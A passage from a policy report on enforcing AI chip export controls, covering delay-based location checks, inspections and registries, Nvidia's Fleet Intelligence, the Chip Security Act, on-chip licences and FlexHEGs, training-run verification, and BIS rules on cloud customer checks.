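A smuggler can easily delay a chip's reply by routing it indirectly, but this only makes the chip look farther away. A regulator can treat any chip that doesn't reply quickly as unverified and send someone to look for it.

It is harder to make a distant chip seem close. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could shorten the delay by using spare fibre and fast connections. This would work if the regulator had assumed normal internet delays to get a more precise estimate, but it would not defeat the strict limit in the example, because no signal can travel faster than light. However, a smuggler who took control of a landmark server could invent the times.

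The smuggler could also extract the chip's secret key, put it in a decoy at the approved site and move the chip. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its attestation system to withstand advanced physical attacks. Such an attack might use an ion beam or a laser microscope. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to extract 10,000 keys.

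Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes a GPU's processing units race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip. In 480 runs on 24 Nvidia H200s, it matched 98.8 per cent of readings to the right GPU, and 100 per cent when it used two readings at a time. But each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and a 1 per cent variation in that time, or 29 milliseconds, would correspond to a distance of 2,900 kilometres. Before the method can replace keys, it needs much steadier timing and tests on more chips and over longer periods.

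Even a perfect system would leave gaps. A chip can't respond to a location check while it is in a box or a warehouse, which is when much of the smuggling happens. Knowing a chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

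### Inspections, inventories and sellers' assurances

Most of the alternatives do not depend on who designed the chip. Avellar and Grunewald compare several that could be working within about a year.

| Method | What the checker does | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Follows a sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records | Low | Forged papers and hidden owners |
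| On-site inspection | Compares chips and serial numbers with records | High | Cost, and replicas like those in the Super Micro case |
| Live video | Directs staff or watches fixed cameras | Medium | Staged or AI-generated pictures |
| Return request | Asks for particular chips within 24 to 48 hours | High | Swapped serial numbers, and the need for secure storage |
| Delay check | Times a signed reply | High | Works only when the chip is installed and connected |

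An inspector needs an accurate inventory to know which chips should be on a site. BIS requires one from certain approved data centres, which also report twice a year, but its general record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a central registry of chips and owners, which BIS could also use to choose chips for return to a nearby US embassy.

Return requests are effective because a small random sample can reveal a large theft. If a share f of the chips is missing and BIS asks for n of them,

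chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a tenth of a data centre's chips are missing, 30 requests have a 96 per cent chance of exposing the theft. If only one in a hundred is missing, a 95 per cent chance requires about 300. The calculation is the same for a TPU as for an Nvidia GPU. A dishonest owner could still attach the requested serial number to another chip, so the embassy would need staff who can recognise a fake.

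Investigators can also hide trackers in shipments. The Tom's Hardware article *U.S. authorities allegedly placed secret tracking devices in AI chip shipments* relays a Reuters report that US authorities did this to selected shipments they thought likely to reach China. Some of the servers contained Nvidia chips and others AMD chips. Trackers can follow chips in transit, which delay checks miss, but they are practical only for a few suspicious orders.

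A seller's assurance that its chips are where they should be is cheaper than any of these methods but much weaker, because the seller profits from the sale and may not know what happened to the chips afterwards. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia's disclosures to the US government about one customer, Megaspeed, were about 50,000 chips short.

### CSET's assessment and the cost

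The most thorough independent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips* by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published in September 2026. They judged each method by whether outsiders can verify the result, how accurate it is, how well it resists tampering and how easily regulators can repeat it. They recommend a central delay-based system, with physical inspections to follow up on its leads.

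CSET considers delay checks more robust than video, inventory software or asking owners to send in chips. Avellar and Grunewald give delay checks and asking owners to send in chips the same high rating. Both reports support using delay checks to cover many chips and inspections for suspicious cases.

CSET concludes that the system would improve enforcement at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. But the method has serious shortcomings that CSET thinks have received too little attention.

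*Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 paper in which IAPS first proposed delay checks, was more positive. It estimated that new firmware, the chip's built-in software, would cost under $1 million. The network would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Both sums are tiny compared with Nvidia's revenue, but they don't include the cost of staff to investigate failed checks, and BIS is short of staff and modern technology.

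Estimates of the time needed vary more. According to Transformer, IAPS thought a system could be ready in as little as six months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as highly feasible but estimates that it would take two to four years.

### What each supplier would have to do

Delay checks work with any accelerator that has a well-protected key and firmware that answers challenges. Public evidence about those features is much better for Nvidia than for its rivals.

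| Supplier | Key and firmware | Who could run the servers | Whether a US rule reaches the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Demonstrated on the H100 | Nvidia, or an independent body | Yes, when exported |
| AMD | Probably suitable after an update, but no known public test | AMD, or an independent body | Yes, when exported |
| Google | Reportedly tracks its own TPUs already | Google at its own sites; an independent body for chips it sells | Yes, when exported |
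| Amazon | No known public test | Amazon at its own sites; an independent body for chips it sells | Yes, when exported |
| Huawei | Would need Huawei's cooperation | A Chinese or international body | Not in practice |

Nvidia's current tracking software supports its last three generations of chips, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says that cryptographic attestation works only on the two newest. The oldest, Hopper, includes the H100 and H200 and accounts for many of the chips already abroad. The H100 test suggests that Nvidia could extend attestation to Hopper.

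AMD would have to do similar work. Avellar and Grunewald say that AMD, like Nvidia, could issue the firmware update. Until someone publicly tests an AMD chip, though, nobody outside the company can say how well its keys would withstand an attack.

Google and Amazon need to provide less evidence of where their chips are while the chips stay in their own buildings. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two Reuters sources who say Google tracks its TPUs across all its data centres to guard against theft. A regulator could accept that data and audit it occasionally. But an outsider would need a way to check the identity of TPUs that Google sells to other companies.

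BIS cannot make Huawei install a tracking function, even where it considers US export rules to apply. This hardly affects smuggling into China, because Chinese chips don't need to be smuggled there. It would matter much more for a worldwide registry of AI compute or a treaty limiting large training runs. Either would require Chinese authorities to accept foreign inspectors, or location checks based on signal delay that both sides trusted.

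### What a common standard would solve

Without a standard, a data centre with chips from four makers might have to install four tracking programs and report to four networks in four formats. A standard could define one challenge, one form of signed reply and one record for the registry. A single network of landmark servers could then check every compliant chip. At IAPS's prices, one network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, while four would cost $10 million to $50 million.

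The larger benefit of a standard would be security. If AMD's keys were easier to extract than Nvidia's, or the reverse, smugglers would prefer the less secure chip. A standard could set a minimum level of protection and require independent laboratories to test it. It would also stop buyers from avoiding tracking by switching from one American designer to another.

A shared network would also make it easier for someone other than the chipmakers to run the servers. CSET recommends an independent organisation certified by BIS, because a chipmaker has a conflict of interest when it polices its own customers. It also wants a single body to be responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after the chip changes owners. That body could be BIS, the designer or an independent organisation. The case against leaving the job to each designer gets stronger as the number of designers grows.

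CSET would nevertheless let each responsible company choose its own method at first, so that the industry can test several before BIS decides whether to mandate one. If BIS sets a standard early, it might copy Nvidia's system because that is the most advanced, but if it waits, the standard would have to replace several systems already in use. BIS could partly avoid these problems by setting the format of the records early and leaving the method open.

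The standard would still need to allow different methods for different sites. Some secure data centres have no outside network connection, so their chips cannot answer a distant server. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an alternative in which machines regularly check that their neighbours are still present. A thief would then have to move the whole group together to avoid an alarm.

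### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a tracking requirement since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group in the House introduced the Chip Security Act. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the bill covers advanced chips by export classification rather than by maker. It would therefore apply to exports by AMD, Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia.

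The House bill would make the Commerce Department require location verification for exported chips, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect. It doesn't mandate delay checks, so a company could instead use on-site audits or, in some cases, certification by an American firm that keeps the chips under secure control. Chipmakers would have to report credible evidence of diversion. The CAIS Action Fund quotes a provision saying that the law does not require a "kill switch" or any other mechanism that may hinder the chip's operation.

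The bill originally gave companies 180 days, which fits IAPS's most optimistic estimate for delay checks but not the estimate of two to four years. Audits and certifications could start sooner and might be the only options for a designer whose firmware was not ready.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Freedom Bunker, which relays reporting by Semafor, Nvidia had told congressional staff in 2025 that tracking would require entirely new technology and would be easy to fool.

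Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives took a different view in private. He told MIT Technology Review that they reacted in technical discussions by saying "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm this. Foster has an interest in showing that his bill is workable, but Nvidia's own product supports his account. In December 2025, the company introduced software that could indicate which country its chips were in.

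It is therefore hard to defend the claim that verifying chip locations is infeasible, at least for Nvidia. A fairer objection is that it is untested, since the public tests involved small numbers of chips and no determined smugglers. That objection is stronger still for AMD and Amazon, whose chips Foster's account does not cover.

Trade groups also warn that tracking would drive foreign buyers to Chinese suppliers, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Some governments may distrust chips that report to American servers, but Huawei's shortage of chips limits how many buyers can switch for now. The CAIS Action Fund argues that tracking might even increase exports, because the United States could approve sales to countries it would otherwise consider too risky.

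### Nvidia's tracking requirement

On 30 November 2026, before Congress acted, Nvidia announced that some AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States must use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the software will verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery.

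An open-source program, which the customer installs on its servers, sends data about the chips to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The program cannot switch a chip off. It was optional at launch, and Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, concluded that smugglers would decline to use it. Earlier in November 2026, Nvidia reportedly made the software a condition for Southeast Asian companies seeking to become official cloud partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. At that time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user.

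The new requirement is a clear improvement, but its reach is small so far. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, less than 2 per cent of the 5.9 million accelerators that Epoch AI expected Nvidia to ship in 2026. Nvidia has not given a timetable or explained how the location checks will work in an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties. A smuggler could also avoid the requirement by buying through a company that is not a specialist AI cloud, or by buying AMD chips.

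### The bill in December 2026

The Senate had already included the Chip Security Act in its version of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee, approved including it in the final version. Eastland reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed and that the chip bills had changed little. That morning, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) had quoted the head of an advocacy group, who put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65 per cent.

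In early December, Congress had neither published nor passed the final package. Eastland describes the requirement as a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring" on advanced chips sent abroad. If the final law accepts inventory monitoring alone, AMD, Google and Amazon could comply without changing their firmware. BIS would then have to decide whether a customer's list of chips is enough evidence or whether to also require proof of location from some of those chips.

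## On-chip controls and workload checks on mixed hardware

A location check can show that an accelerator is in Singapore, but not whether its owner is using it to train a frontier model. Several proposals would add functions to the chip that limit or report how it is used.

| Mechanism | What goes in | What comes out | What people must trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable licence | A signed file with an expiry date and perhaps a compute budget | The chip runs or stops | The signing key and the chip's firmware | A design for AI chips; some other products have similar licences |
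| Link limit | A list of approved chips | Only those chips can read each other's data | The encryption and whoever keeps the list | A design |
| Signed workload report | Code, data and results | A signed statement of how the chips produced the results | The chip's system software and secret key | Limited versions exist |
| Flexible mechanism | The chip's data traffic and an agreed rule | A signed pass or fail, or a block | An extra processor, its sealed case and whoever approves new rules | A design, with a prototype that measures power |

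### Licences that a chip must renew

An operating licence lets a chip run for a limited time. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the US think tank CNAS, proposes a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from running if its firmware was out of date or its licence had expired. A regulator could then disable a smuggled chip by not renewing its licence. This is more reliable than sending a "stop" signal, which the chip's owner could block.

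A licence can also limit how much work a chip does. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a design in which the licence contains a compute budget and the chip counts its own work against it without contacting anyone. Whoever holds the key that signs licences then has the real authority.

CNAS found many of the necessary features on chips already sold by AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia. Apple, for example, uses on-chip security to keep unauthorised applications off iPhones. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) suggests that a firmware update could add a minimal licence to existing AI chips within a year if they have certain common security features. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop protection against an owner who physically tampers with the chip.

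*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a stronger version for future chips, in which thousands of small security blocks each check for authorisation, so an attacker could not defeat the system at a single point. None of this is close to routine use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness and still places hardware-enforced licences among those that need research and development. The Chip Security Act would not require such licences.

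### Limits on links between chips

A regulator could restrict large pre-training runs by limiting how many chips can exchange results. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists this as one option.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains how encryption could enforce such a limit. Each chip has an identity and a list of approved partners. It encrypts its outgoing data and gives the key only to those partners, so other chips cannot read it. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends over its fast links to other GPUs would take work equal to about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power.

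The rule would also have to limit traffic into and out of each group of chips. Otherwise, a developer could join many small groups into a large one. Even a limit of 64 chips would do little to control inference, since one copy of V4 Pro fits on 16 Ascend accelerators.

### Signed reports on workloads

Attestation, which proves a chip's identity in the location checks described earlier, can also certify what work the chip did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes certificates stating that particular code and data produced a particular model. The certificate can identify the code and data by their hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the original, so the developer doesn't have to publish either.

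A verifier has to trust the chip's secret key and its secure boot, a feature that allows only approved system software to start. Many proposals also use Confidential Computing, which hides data and programs from whoever operates the machine. Baker and colleagues report that Nvidia, Huawei, Graphcore and Google have built or announced versions of it. The UK AI Security Institute used existing versions to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic.

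Signed reports could also be used to add up the computing work behind a model. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip attach a tally to the data it sends. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would send back a tally of 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 a second time and report 5,000. The chips therefore have to keep a separate count for each source. For a million sources, the list would take up only about 30 megabytes.

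A cluster with chips from several makers would need a common format for these tallies and a common definition of an operation. One chip without the function would leave a gap in the record. A certificate for a declared job doesn't prove that the chips did nothing else, unless the system software records everything and the owner cannot switch the recording off.

### Flexible mechanisms

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are meant to let authorities change the rules without replacing the chips, because a government may not know today which rule it will need in five years. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a tamper-proof case containing the accelerator and a small "guarantee processor" that monitors the data going in and out. The processor could, for example, certify without revealing the exact figure that a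 training run stayed below an agreed amount of compute. It could also block a run that broke the rule.

Changing a rule could require signatures from several governments, so that no single one could impose its own rules. All parties would need to be able to inspect the processor's design and monitor its manufacture. Some rules would still be impossible to enforce. If a model is searching for weaknesses in a computer system, the processor can't detect whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

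Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs. Older chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to become too weak for frontier development, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

A quicker option is to put the guarantee processor in the network card that connects an accelerator to the rest of the cluster. The card can treat the accelerator as a black box, which makes this the best FlexHEG design for mixed hardware. But it still has to fit each company's systems. Large cloud companies have their own network equipment and would find it costly to replace. Google's TPUs pose another problem because they pass data to one another across a grid. If one chip failed inside a permanently sealed case, the others would have to send their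 data around it.

### One design or several

An on-chip control that covers several chipmakers needs several security designs, sets of keys and independent audits. CNAS argued in 2024 that only a few countries would have to cooperate because they contained the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips. That is still largely true of the best chips, but those countries don't control Huawei's Ascend chips.

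The security record of high-performance chips is not reassuring. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies. Manufacturers can correct some flaws with new firmware, but flaws in the hardware usually last as long as the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

A developer who wants to avoid a control will look for the least secure chip available in large enough numbers. A weak chip that is scarce matters little for a frontier training run, but it may be enough for a small group that wants to run a finished model. On the other hand, if every maker used the same security design, a single flaw could expose all their chips.

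#### Example – Five makers (illustrative figures)

Suppose five makers have equal market shares, and any security design has an independent 20 per cent chance of a serious flaw.

| | One shared design | Five separate designs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one flawed design | 20% | 67% |
| Chance that every chip is exposed | 20% | 0.03% |
| Average share of chips exposed | 20% | 20% |

Separate designs make it harder to deny compute to a determined evader, who needs only one flawed design, but they suit a system that tracks most of the world's compute, because it would rarely fail everywhere at once. Having more than one company sign licences offers similar protection. If a single company signed them for every chip and then collapsed or lost its key, chips everywhere could stop working as their licences expired.

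The real market is less balanced. Nvidia supplies more than 60 per cent of new computing power, so a flaw in its chips alone would expose most of the supply. A shared design might also be less than 20 per cent likely to have a flaw, because experts could concentrate on testing it.

Petrie and Aarne suggest combining the two approaches by putting guarantee processors from different manufacturers in the same device and letting them vote. If each of three processors has the 20 per cent chance of a flaw given above, the chance that at least two are flawed is about 10 per cent. They caution that a single compromised processor might still be able to sabotage the chip.

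### Re-running part of a training job

A verifier can also check a developer's account by repeating some of the work. During training, developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights at that moment. The check would work as follows:

1. The developer hands over hashes of the code, data and checkpoints, which prevents later changes.
2. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
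3. Trusted machines load the first checkpoint of each pair and repeat the training up to the second.
4. The verifier compares the result with the checkpoint that the developer saved.

Rerunning a few steps from a fixed checkpoint, with fixed data, should give almost the same result each time. Repeating the whole run would be too expensive. Starting it again from different random weights wouldn't help either, because *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two runs that faithfully follow the same procedure would then produce different and equally valid models.

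A dishonest developer could try to invent records or join records from different jobs. Random samples would probably miss the few places where the records join, so Baker and colleagues also recommend running tests that need little compute on every segment. A verifier can also require a random order for the training data, which makes a false history harder to prepare. This requirement does not work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data during training. Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences, and new ways to cheat may appear.

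### Why honest runs differ

Computers store most numbers in AI models in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. The sum of three or more numbers can therefore depend on the order in which they are added.

#### Example – Adding three numbers

A computer that keeps three significant digits has to add 1,000, 4 and 4.

- If it starts with the large number, 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again.
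- If it starts with the small numbers, 4 + 4 = 8. Then 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

The exact answer is 1,008, so both results are slightly wrong, although the computer followed its rules correctly each time.

Accelerators keep more digits, but a matrix multiplication can add thousands of products. The order of addition depends on how the kernel divides the work, and different chips need different kernels. Even successive chips from one maker differ in precision. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) cites tests showing that Nvidia's V100, A100 and H100 add up products with 24, 25 and 26 bits of precision respectively. The matrix units in Nvidia's GPUs generally follow no numerical standard, according to *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025).

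*Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains that even the same hardware can produce different results if it schedules the work differently. A verifier who demanded an exact match would therefore reject honest developers. Small differences can also grow during training, because each step starts from the previous step's result. This is another reason to re-run short segments.

### Tolerances and exact replay

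The simplest solution is to accept small differences in results. *TAO* (2025) sets a permitted range for each type of operation, using mathematical limits on rounding errors and measurements of actual errors. If two parties disagree about a result, the method narrows the dispute to a single operation, which takes little compute to check. Developers can keep their own fast kernels, and the method works with chips from any maker. But a range wide enough for many kinds of chips may also let more cheating go undetected.

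Deterministic kernels always add numbers in the same order, so a chip gives the same answer every time. They are sometimes slower, and chips with different arithmetic can still give different answers. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports exact matches across three types of GPU, all made by Nvidia. The method calculates with extra precision, rounds the results and records the rounding decisions for the verifier to copy. The larger of its two models had 117 million parameters, and V4 Pro has more than 13,000 times as many.

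Re-running the job on the same type of chip avoids differences between designs, but verifiers would then need trusted machines for each important Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei chip. Amazon's Trainium chips are mostly in its own data centres, so a verifier might have to get its test machines from a company it was checking.

Rival governments have a harder problem, because a verifier may suspect that the other side's chips contain hidden functions that falsify the test. Baker and colleagues suggest having the developer port the program to the verifier's hardware, where it should give approximately the same results. This check would take less work if programs were easier to port. A verifier could also imitate the chip in software, since *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* provides models of the matrix units in several AMD chips. But one expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating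 an AI chip takes about 10,000 times as much computing, so this would be practical only for tiny parts of a job.

### Monitoring from outside the chip

Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's power use without help from the chipmaker. They can then check whether the declared jobs account for all the computing time. For training, Baker and colleagues give a formula that amounts to

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

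#### Example – Unexplained chip-hours (illustrative figures)

Inspectors find that 10,000 H100s ran for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The developer proves that it carried out a training job of 7 × 10^24 operations.

| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.5 million | 0.7 million |
| 40% | 4.9 million | 2.3 million |

If the chips really achieved 40 per cent, the unexplained time would be enough for about a sixth of GPT-4's training. But inspectors who assumed 40 per cent would raise a false alarm if an honest developer achieved only 30.

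Mixed hardware makes workload checks harder because inspectors need a good estimate of the utilisation each chip can reach with its current software. In the Shenzhen team's work on V4 Pro, better software raised the Ascend 910C's utilisation from about 12 to 34 per cent. Inspectors who knew only the first figure would not notice if a developer finished its declared job in about a third of the expected time and used the rest for something else.

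Power meters can show that supposedly idle chips are busy, but not which model is running. The energy used per operation also varies with the chip, the number format and the temperature. A few meters are enough for a whole building, but they also measure cooling and other equipment. Measuring each chip separately would be more precise but might require thousands of sensors and changes to the servers.

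Network monitors, or taps, record a sample of the data passing between machines. They can show that a group of chips is working on one large job, and perhaps that the traffic does not match the job the developer declared. Capturing all the traffic would require redesigning equipment that is often proprietary or built into the same package as the accelerator, so taps that did this would again depend on the chipmakers. Encryption also hides the content unless the developer shares the key, so a link limit that relied on encryption could make network monitoring less useful.

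On-site inspectors can look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators, but they can only visit sites they know about. Governments would have to rely on satellite images, intelligence work and whistleblowers to find secret data centres. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors to GPT-4, any of whom might have reported a serious violation. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner than the technical checks, although a small, carefully chosen team might keep a secret. AI systems that take over engineering work would also reduce the number of potential witnesses.

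Even good sensors leave a margin of error, so Baker and colleagues consider outside monitoring best suited to rules that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing. That amount will become more dangerous as data centres grow and developers need less compute to reach a given capability.

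## How cloud customer checks work and which rules require them

In a customer check, a cloud provider finds out who wants to rent its accelerators, then tracks how much the customer uses. Providers are well placed to do this because they already charge customers for the chips they use and can stop the work. Their billing gives them much of the information about chip use that inspectors outside a data centre would have to infer. A provider that rents out Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainiums can use the same customer records for all of them, so a greater variety of chips adds little effort.

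### The steps of a check

The provider starts by identifying the buyer. It asks for the company's name, registration, address and payment details, and compares them with public registers. The internet address from which the customer logs in gives a rough location. Virtual private networks can hide that location, and shell companies can hide who owns a customer, according to Tan (2026) in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

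The provider therefore has to find the beneficial owner, meaning whoever ultimately owns or controls the buyer, and the end user, whose work will run on the chips. For example, a start-up in Singapore may belong to a Caribbean holding company owned by a company in Shenzhen, and may resell its capacity to someone else. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to know about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not give them that information.

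The next step is to screen all these names against government lists, such as the US Entity List. A clean result is weak evidence, because a listed company can rent through a subsidiary with another name. In 2025, BIS extended the list's restrictions to such subsidiaries with its "50% Affiliates Rule", then suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 (BIS, 2025). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027. The chip rules have a separate test based on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. A parent headquartered in Shenzhen counts under that test even if it is on no list.

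The provider then estimates how much compute the customer will use and compares it with any legal limit. Depending on the result and the law, it accepts the customer, reports the rental, applies for a licence or refuses. It keeps the evidence for each decision, since a regulator or chip supplier may ask for it. It also has to repeat the check from time to time, because a customer can change owners or start renting far more chips.

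### What a provider can see without reading customer data

A provider's billing system records which chips a customer used, how many, where and for how long. The provider can also take the network and power measurements that outside inspectors would use, all without opening the customer's files.

The billing records also put an upper limit on the customer's computing:

operations ≤ number of chips × seconds used × peak operations per second

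Suppose a customer rents 750 H100s for a year, or 6.57 million chip-hours. At the chip's 16-bit peak of 990 trillion operations a second, the customer could perform at most 2.3 × 10^25 operations. At a more realistic 30 per cent of the peak, the total is about 7 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the number used to train GPT-4.

The purpose of the work is harder to determine. A large training run keeps many linked chips busy for weeks, while the load from a public chatbot usually rises and falls with the time of day. A steady load on linked chips is a good reason to ask questions, but a long scientific simulation may produce much the same pattern.

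How much the provider sees also depends on what it rents out. In co-location, the data centre supplies only space, power and cooling for the customer's own servers, so the operator may not know which accelerators they contain. A provider that runs the customer's training software as a service sees much more. According to Tan, cloud providers generally say they do not monitor workloads, partly to protect customers' privacy, although they are technically able to.

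### Why renting did not count as an export

BIS advised in January 2009 that renting out computing capacity is not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), and confirmed this advice in 2014. Similarly, BIS did not consider a program exported if a foreigner used it on an American server without being able to download it.

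This advice did not matter much for AI until BIS began restricting chip sales. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries in October 2023 if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether this included renting the chips to one. The article adds that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced chips, partly because data centres there rented them to Chinese companies.

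BIS can attach conditions to the export of American chips to a data centre in Malaysia, but no export takes place when a data centre in Virginia buys the same chips from an American seller, even if the buyer is a foreign company's subsidiary. Tan therefore favours closing off Chinese companies' access to data centres in both places at once, because a rule for foreign data centres alone would encourage those companies to rent in the United States. He suspects that some already do, but that most prefer third countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home.

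### Earlier attempts to require checks

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity and beneficial owners of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal relied on emergency economic powers, so it would have applied whether or not renting computing power counted as an export, and it would have covered data centres in the United States. The department had not finalised the proposal when the Trump administration took office in January 2025 and revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty.

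The outgoing Biden administration published the broader AI Diffusion Rule that same month. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries and a special authorisation for approved data centres. The rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also added a control on the weights of some advanced models. That could have limited renting, because a company that trains a model on rented chips abroad usually wants the finished weights. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

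The Remote Access Security Act would instead change the legal definition by treating remote access as an export. The House passed an earlier version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed the present bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Customer checks would be required only after BIS wrote rules under its new authority. Providers would then have to verify that their buyers and end users were either unrestricted or licensed. BIS could punish companies that failed to do so, whether their data centres were in the United States or abroad.

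The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November. If it does not do so before this Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

| Measure | Who would check customers | Location of data centres | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal of January 2024 | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | United States and abroad | Not final when the administration changed |
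| AI Diffusion Rule | Mainly exporters and approved data centres | Abroad | Never enforced, now rescinded |
| Remote Access Security Act | Cloud providers, once BIS writes rules | United States and abroad | Through the House but not the Senate |
| BIS rule of November 2026 | Exporters and data-centre operators | Abroad | In force |

### The BIS rule of November 2026

BIS issued a new rule on remote access without waiting for the Senate, and it took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule concerns companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. These are called "restricted companies" below.

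A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The rule covers listed chips and computers, as well as related software and technology, but not HBM sold separately. Morrison Foerster say suppliers cannot use the usual exemption for foreign-made products with only a small share of American content.

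The rule applies to data centres in every foreign country, including those owned by American companies. Google, for example, would need a licence to ship TPUs to its own site in Singapore if it knew the site would rent more than about 325 seventh-generation TPUs to a restricted company. Sites that share work over a network as a single system count as one data centre.

Each party in the supply chain has its own duties:

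- Data-centre operators must find out whether restricted companies or persons own or control their customers, directly or indirectly. They also need to know whether a customer trains or supplies AI models for a restricted company.
- Exporters must obtain and keep records of the data centre's customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If they ship chips without a licence, they must warn the recipient that a later change of use may require one.
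- Anyone who holds the chips after delivery must get a licence before using them to supply more than the limit to restricted companies. This applies even to an operator that had no part in importing them.

An exporter cannot protect itself by avoiding awkward questions. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. If a data centre cannot or will not describe its customer checks, the exporter has to resolve that warning sign before shipping.

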